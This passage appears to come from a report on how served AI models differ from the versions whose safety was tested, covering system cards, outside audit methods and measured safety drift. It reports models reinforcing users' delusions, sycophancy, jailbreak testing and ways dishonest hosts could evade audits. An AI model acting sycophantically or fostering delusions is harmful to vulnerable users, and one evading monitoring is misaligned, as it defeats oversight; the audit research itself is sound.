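The virology score barely changed, while cooperation with a malicious system prompt doubled. The company explained the doubling as a side effect of the model following system prompt instructions better. OpenAI had also listed better instruction following as one of two improvements to o1 when it argued that the earlier results still applied. An improvement that sounds harmless, and that most customers want, can make a model easier to misuse.

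These figures compare whole releases, which are much further apart than two checkpoints from the last weeks of one training run, so they probably overstate how much o1 changed. Capabilities sometimes change too. The score on scientific figures more than doubled because xAI had trained Grok 4.20 to work with images. Some measures of conduct were stable. One of xAI's sycophancy tests gave 36% for Grok 4 and 35% for the single-agent Grok 4.20.

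By this standard, OpenAI's division of the o1 tests was partly sensible. It ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on the release, since late training could most easily have changed those results. But the outside red teamers, who also examined conduct, had the near-final checkpoint. xAI gave its early snapshot to outside testers who studied refusals and scheming, which an early snapshot is least suited to testing. The company's own tests of the final checkpoint make up for some of this, but they don't replace an independent evaluation.

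### Risk judgements carried between models

Developers use a similar inference to compare one model with another. xAI kept its assessment of Grok 4's hacking risk for Grok 4 Fast, which solved 30% of the challenges in a hacking benchmark without help. Grok 4 had solved 43%, according to the later card. If the stronger model was acceptable, the weaker one should be too, provided it has equally good safeguards and similar users.

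Anthropic has relied on this reasoning repeatedly in 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic accepted Claude Opus 4.7's biological risk because it was already comfortable with Mythos, a stronger model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic started its overall assessment of catastrophic risk from the finding that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos is a good way to judge whether Opus 4.7 has crossed a capability threshold. The comparison is less useful for choosing safeguards, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, while anyone could use Opus 4.7.

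When a developer bases one model's risk assessment on another's, the new assessment can also become outdated if the original does. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's view that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model itself would act against its developers' intentions. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning signs. By September, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. That uncertainty presumably applies to Opus 5 too, although its weights had not changed.

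### Why developers test early

Testing only the final checkpoint would solve some of these problems, but human trials are slow. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had 16 participants work on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths, with 16 hours allowed for the task. Experts then had to grade the results. Repeating this after every late adjustment would delay the release, or the developer might run fewer trials.

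Early testing also gives developers time to act on the results. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions, which they could hardly do if the evaluators received the model on launch day. If a tester finds that a model helps with a type of cyberattack, the developer may want to retrain it. The retrained model is a new checkpoint, so the tester's report describes a version that will never be released. If every test had to use the released weights, testers would have to start again after each fix, which could discourage developers from making small fixes shortly before a launch.

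A limited release can allow more time for testing. During the partner preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI said it would continue testing before the wider release.

Developers can also reuse attacks found in slow early testing as a quick check on the final version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept jailbreaks from previous testing periods and ran them again on the new model. Old attacks may make a model look safer than it is if it has trained on similar ones, so in its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data. Reusing attacks seems to address much of the developers' concern about time, because people can look for new weaknesses in an early checkpoint and a computer can then check in hours whether the release still has them. This check will not reveal a new weakness that the last round of training introduced.

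### Cards that change after release

A card's date can matter as much as its title, because developers can revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had revised it on three dates by the end of the month. On 9 September, it explained more clearly which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected the results it had published 19 days earlier for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

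OpenAI also added appendices to the card on GPT-6 Sol, on GPT-6 Luna and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, but kept the old results in the main text. Two people could therefore cite the Astra card accurately for the same type of behaviour and give different numbers.

It can also be unclear which version of an older model Astra was compared with. OpenAI used the latest versions of Astra's predecessors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but in September 2026 Chat had an August version of Sol and Codex had a July version. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Since the tasks came from Codex, the comparison was probably with the July version rather than the August version people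 used in Chat.

Anthropic revises its cards too. Two days after releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it updated its description of their safeguards and added a note that some concerns in the card about the model's welfare applied to the previous version. Even a minor correction can change which configuration a result describes. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the stated conditions of one capability test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

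## Can an outsider tell which version is being served?

A customer can usually find out the name of the model that answered a request, and often its snapshot identifier, but has to trust the provider that both are accurate. Researchers have tried to check providers' claims by searching public documents for links between safety tests and products, and by running statistical tests on the models' answers. Some of the statistical tests are now cheap enough for anyone to run every hour. They can show that something has changed, but not whether the version being served is the one the developer tested for safety.

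### What public documents reveal

To measure how much outsiders can find out, Abraham and Bucknall wrote 29 questions for developers on topics such as version identifiers, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. They applied this Silent Updates Scorecard to nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the passage that supported each score. A co-author checked this evidence but did not rescore the providers, so it is unclear how closely two independent scorers would have agreed. The most reliable results are probably those for questions that every developer failed, because the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting them.

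The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8, although Meta limited access to its API for part of the study, which restricted what the scorer could check. The totals mix very different things. A developer earns one point for a machine-readable changelog and one point for naming the snapshot it tested. The answers to single questions are more informative:

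| What an outsider would need | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The identity of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
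| A way to match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the developer that names its tested snapshot, but it gets only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores from several snapshots. Even where the identifier in the system card matches the one in an API response, a customer can't verify which weights produced the answer, because the identifier in the response is just text that Anthropic's server fills in. It also doesn't cover the system prompt or the classifiers.

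Even for a well-documented model like GPT-5, an outsider may be unable to match the published safety scores to the version being served. Suppose a company's software uses the API snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and an auditor wants to know whether OpenAI's scores apply to it. The GPT-5 system card lists scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but OpenAI did not state in the card which dated snapshot produced them, so the auditor has to guess. The snapshot's date is the day GPT-5 launched, so it is reasonable to guess that the tested version was the same or nearly the same, but some of the scores published at o1's launch came from an earlier checkpoint.

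The auditor can't tell which content rules applied during the tests, because OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, not particular versions. The remaining option is to rerun the tests on the API and compare the scores with the results OpenAI published by category. But OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, and the auditor would have to consider whether that restriction might apply to this work.

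Hosts also make it harder to tell which version is being served. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria that Abraham and Bucknall set for them, but only one of those six, Together AI, discloses numerical precision. Customers of the other five may therefore not know exactly what they are getting.

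*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) met all three of its requirements. A provider's documentation had to identify the version it evaluated, give the served version an identifier that API users can see, and explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old safety claims.

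### Why probing a live system doesn't identify the cause

The ICML audit also included four small experiments on live systems. One looked at replies that steer a user away from a harmful request without openly refusing it. Another compared several endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) for DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated requests under fixed settings for 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date.

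None of the probes could establish why the responses differed. If one host's copy of DeepSeek V3 answers a question that another host's copy declines, the refusal could come from compressed weights, a hidden system prompt, a filter in front of the model or different sampling settings. Only the host can separate these explanations, by changing one component while holding the others fixed. The 30-day probe has the same problem, since a new classifier and new weights can look alike from outside. The differences between languages may not involve any change of version, because the same weights can behave differently in English and in Swahili, but they do mean that an English safety test covers only part of what that version does.

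An outsider cannot reliably find out by asking the model to explain its behavior. The LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model under one name. On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt. The model never cited the rule on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have inserted it, and the caller cannot tell which.

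Models also can't reliably identify themselves. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models who they were, and the answers gave at best the model family and developer. Fewer than 5% of answers about the number of parameters or the precision of the weights were right. A short system prompt telling the models that they were Meta's Llama usually made them say so.

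### Comparing two samples of text

Statistical tests avoid the model's own account and compare what it writes with a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source, P, and from the API, Q, and tests the hypothesis that P = Q. Their preferred measure of the difference is

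D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E means an average, p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. (Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy.) Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

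If both sources served the same model, D would be close to zero but rarely exactly zero, because sampling is random. To check whether chance could explain a D of 6, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the sources serve the same model.

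Gao and colleagues tested whether they could detect models that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). They used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, for a total of 250 answers per source. The test's median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) was 77.4%, so an audit would miss a typical altered model about one time in four. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though this matters less if the two behave almost identically.

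The test can detect a change in a model even when the prompts are unrelated to what was changed. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code and tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. After a single pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. This is useful to an outsider, who rarely knows what a provider might have altered.

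In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. Eleven, including every one from the AI search company Perplexity, produced text that differed detectably from the output of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The hosts may well have changed their systems since then, but at the time the same model name could refer to noticeably different models at different companies.

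The method depends on having a trustworthy reference. Anybody with enough computing power can run Meta's published weights, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. For these closed models, a tester can only compare the API with itself at an earlier date. That comparison can reveal a later change, but it will miss any difference that already existed at release between the model being served and the one in the system card.

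### Hourly checks for a few dollars a year

Sending hundreds of long requests every hour soon gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Along with the token the model chose, some APIs can return the logarithms of the probabilities it gave its leading candidates for that token. These numbers contain far more information than the token alone, so the researchers send just the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities.

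The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different chips. The researchers therefore average several responses. If *aᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier sample, *bᵢ* is its average in the later one, and *n* is the number of tokens observed, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Random reshuffling then shows how large S could be by chance.

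Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

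They then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Random noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but they may have missed smaller changes. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which fits the company's statement that it does not silently change models in its API.

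The researchers could not confirm what had happened in these cases. The hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of earlier suspected changes, and xAI and the host Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 may have been trivial. On an endpoint from the host Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The method also needs the provider's cooperation. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, only 23% returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. The checks still worked on OpenAI's own API.

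*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. The researchers look for prompts, called border inputs, on which two tokens tie as the most probable. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. On a border input, tiny variations in the computation make the answer alternate between the two tied tokens. Even a slight change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie, and then one token appears every time. Exact ties should be almost impossible in theory, but they are fairly common because computers store numbers with limited precision.

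The tester first collects 50 answers to each border input and later collects three more. With one input, the later sample would often mislead, because if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which looks just like a broken tie. The researchers use five inputs and average the differences. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all five look broken by luck is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The tester is very unlikely to mistake a broken tie for an intact one, because the original 50 answers would almost certainly have included both tokens.

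Hourly checks with this approach cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.9, while the best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters, and a customer who didn't read the changelog could have missed the switch.

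A broader survey found border inputs on about 78% of 131 endpoints. It excluded endpoints costing more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models. The method also fails when a provider hides a model's reasoning, because outsiders cannot see the first token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, notes that customers also cannot verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens they pay for, which is often more than ten times the number in the answer. A customer who suspects that a provider has shortened a model's thinking time therefore has no independent record to check.

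### Honest variation and deliberate evasion

These tests assume that the provider is not trying to defeat them, but Cai and colleagues studied providers that are. A dishonest host could send most requests to the advertised model and a minority to a cheaper copy. When compressed 8-bit copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A host could also recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A message containing only the letter "x" would be easy to recognise, although a host that gave such requests special treatment would risk a scandal if discovered.

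Cai and colleagues got weaker results than Gao and colleagues even when nothing was done to evade the test. On smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when the compressed copy supplied every answer. Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% may be higher partly because it also covers watermarks and coarser four-bit compression, which are probably easier to detect. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals.

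Resellers have a motive to substitute cheaper models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", indirect services that sell access to well-known models, and notes that few systematic audits of this market exist.

Honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way. They choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, so a test that flags every departure from the reference will wrongly flag some honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated two older tests to tolerate this variation. Given 200 requests, neither could then detect a host that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers.

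Their own test makes use of the fact that a change of settings affects all the answers, while occasional substitution affects only some. For each answer, it calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ measures how surprising token *t* is to the advertised model, Hₜ is the surprise one would expect on average, and σₜ² is its variance. The tester adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores for the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

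With 200 requests, this test falsely flagged endpoints that served the stated model at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, but the tester must have the model's weights, so the method can't be used on closed models.

The test performed worst in the case most relevant to version drift, when the substitute for the open model Qwen3.8-27B was its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When the same predecessor came from another host, the test detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. An outsider may therefore easily notice a switch to an unrelated model but miss a mixture of the current release and the previous one.

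### A changed model is not necessarily a less safe one

A positive result from any of these tests shows only that the outputs have changed. The cause could be a safety fix, a new chip or a serious fault. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of distance with accuracy on a programming test and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). In several cases, two versions wrote very different code but scored almost the same, often because both were mostly wrong.

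These tests can also miss an important safety change. A monitor that sent only harmless one-letter prompts such as "x" would probably have failed to detect Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, because those prompts contain nothing for the classifier to block. To notice the update, a tester would have had to send biology questions and count how many Fable itself answered. Changes to a system prompt are easier to detect because the model reads the prompt before it produces its first token.

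Testing whether a model's conduct has become worse requires questions about conduct and a measure of how much the answers vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts by comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. The full set of questions includes 180 on whether the model seeks more resources or access than it needs, 180 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Another AI model sorts the answers. The method can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, and when it finds no change, it gives a limit on how large an undetected change could be.

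Kaplan tested the method by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An outsider who tested only the default setting could have concluded that the model was unchanged while customers who had switched off reasoning to save money got worse answers. Kaplan deliberately changed two small models, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

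A tester can combine the methods by running a short check every hour and the longer set of questions only when the check finds a change. The short check can miss new classifiers, so it also makes sense to repeat some safety questions on a fixed schedule. A position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, recommends a similar approach for research that relies on commercial models. Each paper would come with a few repeatable checks, including some on refusals, a record of the model and settings, and a script for rerunning the checks. Readers could then find out whether the model had changed since publication, even if they couldn't tell why.

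### What terms of service forbid

Some contracts restrict this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could affect benchmarking at six of the nine developers. Only Cohere bans it explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, in wording that could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

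Counting broad clauses together with an explicit ban probably exaggerates the problem. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI and xAI endpoints for months and published the results. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Vague clauses could still discourage a small research group that can't risk a legal dispute or losing its account.

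Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. A provider notified before a test could give the tester special treatment, but notice after the test would avoid this.

### Content hashes and hardware attestation

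Providers could also supply evidence, such as a content hash, that outsiders can check without sending thousands of prompts. A content hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same hash. Replicate identifies its hosted versions by content hash. Abraham and Bucknall argue that a tester who records the hash during an evaluation and sees the same one a year later can verify that the two versions are identical down to the last bit.

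That conclusion depends on trusting Replicate to run the version it names. Someone who has a copy of the files can calculate the hash, but an API customer sees only the string that the host reports. The provider can also change a system prompt, classifier or router without altering the hash if it is stored outside the hashed files. Still, publishing hashes would be an easy improvement for closed models, because a hash does not reveal the weights. A developer could print the hash of the tested weights in a system card and return the hash of the served weights with each API response. A mismatch would then be obvious, and the developer would have to lie to hide it, not just leave something out.

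Hardware attestation reduces the need for trust. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot copy. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected one, the customer knows that the expected code and weights are running, provided that the chip maker is honest and its design has no serious flaw.

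The slowdown looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Output fell by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but busy commercial services rarely work that way. A very large model spread across many chips might lose more output.

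Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the chip maker as well, but they are far too slow for a chatbot. One such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Chauvin and colleagues' study of log probabilities.

Attestation is useful only if customers know what measurement to expect. Cai and colleagues say this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of the weights. For safety, the developer would also have to publish the measurement of the version it evaluated. Otherwise, a customer could confirm that the provider was running a particular set of weights without knowing whether anyone had tested them.

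The proof does not cover system prompts and classifiers unless the provider includes them in the measurement. Including them would make the proof more informative, but the measurement would then change whenever the provider fixed a typo in the prompt or retrained a classifier. Customers would see a mismatch each time and would need a public changelog to find out whether the change mattered.

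## How much does safety behaviour change between versions?

Measured differences between versions range from one or two answers in fifty to a reversal, in which a model went from mostly encouraging a user's delusions to mostly resisting them. Researchers have studied the question since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou examined how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing over time. Many of the comparisons are small, so a small difference may be due to chance.

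### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful requests to each of two versions. The older version refuses 475 of them (95%) and the newer one 460 (92%). If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.92 × 0.08/500) ≈ 0.0156

or about 1.6 percentage points. At the usual 5% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.05 points here, so a drop of 3 points narrowly fails to establish a change. It doesn't show that the versions are equally safe either. The true drop could plausibly be anything from zero to 6 points, and at the upper end the newer version would let through about twice as many harmful requests.

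A tester who sends the same 500 prompts to both versions can learn more by comparing them prompt by prompt. If *b* is the number of prompts that only the older version refused, *c* the number that only the newer one refused, and *n* the total, then

fall in refusal rate = (b − c)/n

disagreement = (b + c)/n

The disagreement is the share of prompts on which the two versions' outcomes differ. In the example, *b* exceeds *c* by 15, so the disagreement could be as low as 3% or as high as 13%. It would be 3% if the newer version answered 15 prompts that the older one refused and treated all the others the same way. It would be 13% if the newer version answered 40 prompts that the older one refused and refused all 25 that the older one answered.

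With 15 changes, all from refusing to answering, the tester can be confident that the newer version refuses less, because chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 16,000 times. A split of 40 to 25 is compatible with chance at the 5% level, but it would mean that about one prompt in eight got a different outcome. A company that relied on some of those refusals might notice the difference long before the average refusal rate moved.

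Some disagreement between versions is random, because the same version can answer a prompt differently each time it is run. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, ran each prompt three times and found inconsistent answers on up to 21% of prompts. To account for this, they compared the disagreement between two surfaces with the disagreement between repeated runs on one surface. The same correction works for refusals. If one version refuses a prompt with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, single runs of the two disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these same-version probabilities from the disagreement between versions leaves (p − q)². For a prompt that one version refuses 90% of the time and the other 60%,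 the versions disagree 42% of the time, but 33 of those percentage points are noise and only 9 come from the change.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that operators of AI systems report "update drift" alongside figures such as cost and the number of cases passed to humans. One reasonable way to measure it would be how much more often two versions disagree than noise alone would explain. Readers can't calculate this from most published comparisons, which give only average scores.

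### The chat app and the API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of how models behave in an app and through an API. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user, instructed to be a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking. Each of 14 opening messages started one conversation with each model in the ChatGPT app and one through the API. The openings covered subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, weather control and the early signs of mania. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes the lifts in the building are responding to their thoughts, and wants a list of tasks to match this state of mind.

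Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3 and could mark several in one reply. These are the average totals per reply, with standard errors in brackets:

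| Model and surface | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, chat app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, chat app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. The gap of 5.3 is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations each for the API and the app. It is also as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 within the app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API, but the difference in harmful behaviour was less than half a standard error. The difference in protective behaviour was larger, at 1.8 standard errors, but also not significant at the 5% level.

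For GPT-4o, the gap between the app and the API also narrowed as the conversation went on. It was widest at the start, and after about turn 15 the two scored similarly on escalation and on reinforcing delusions. A short test would therefore have made the app look much safer than it was in long conversations.

OpenAI's router may explain part of the gap. It could move sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that it was active in the API. Some of the app replies they attributed to GPT-4o could therefore have come from a safer model. The results by topic are consistent with this. In the app, protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour in three of the five GPT-4o conversations about mania or psychosis, where a router that detects distress would be most likely to switch models, but in none of the five about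 conspiracies. One assistant also wrote that a GPT-4o chat "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o".

The grading was rough. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and their scores for harmful advice at 0.09, which is close to no agreement. Random grading errors usually blur a difference between versions and are unlikely to create one, but a grader's expectations could create one, and the assistants' notes show that they knew which model they were grading. The overall pattern was the same when GPT-5 graded the conversations, although half of them involved its own model family.

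Kirgis and colleagues also sent their API requests through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so they could not fully separate the behaviour of OpenAI's API from any changes OpenRouter might have made. They assumed the app and the API used the same underlying models because OpenAI's documentation presented these two API names as matching ChatGPT. Their tests also used a simulated user who was willing to be led astray, so they provide little evidence of how often such conversations happen.

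Larger studies with ordinary test questions have found smaller gaps. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their apps with the closest matching API models. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds, so that model updates between the two tests could not explain any difference. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 within the API. Six of the nine tests measured general ability and the others covered bias, sycophancy and factual reliability, so the average does not measure safety.

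Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the apps. They added system prompts that people had circulated as the apps' own, and varied the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning. These changes sometimes affected the results but did not reliably make them match the apps' results. An outside tester with only API access therefore can't count on reproducing an app's behaviour by copying its instructions.

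Encarnación and colleagues tested safety and bias by putting 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant in the ChatGPT app and through the API. With web search off, the app was 2 or 3 points less accurate than the API. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one of the two tests it reversed whether the app or the API did better. Search could therefore affect accuracy more than the choice between app and API. The app and the API also often differed in which questions they declined to answer.

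In these comparisons, models usually look a little better through the API than in their apps. On the personality questionnaires in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models also came across as less hostile through the API, although it is unclear what a scale designed for humans measures in a chatbot. GPT-4o, which behaved much worse through the API, seems to be the exception. This is another reason to suspect that something specific to ChatGPT, such as the router, was protecting its users.

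### One alias in August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with results from mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. The August results came from their co-author Sam Paech, who had run Spiral-Bench, his own test, on the same two API names. Kirgis and colleagues had adapted their method from that test. The comparison covered the same 14 opening messages and used GPT-5's grades for both sets of results.

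In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but in October that ratio was roughly reversed. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much protective behaviour as harmful behaviour, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, though they probably would have if the simulated user or the grader had caused the reversal.

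The most likely cause is an update to GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI began releasing on 3 October. According to OpenAI's documentation, `gpt-5-chat-latest` pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot in use in ChatGPT, so the alias should have switched to the updated model when ChatGPT did. The update also targeted the kind of conversation Kirgis and colleagues were testing. The link is unproven, because OpenAI's release note covers only ChatGPT, and "early October" could mean a day or two before the update.

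OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's 15 August and 3 October versions. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Scores improved in 12 of 13 categories of harmful content, many of which had little to do with distress, and fell only for extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. The new version also resisted all four groups of jailbreaks better, but its rate of factual errors on a set of short questions rose from 49% to 52%.

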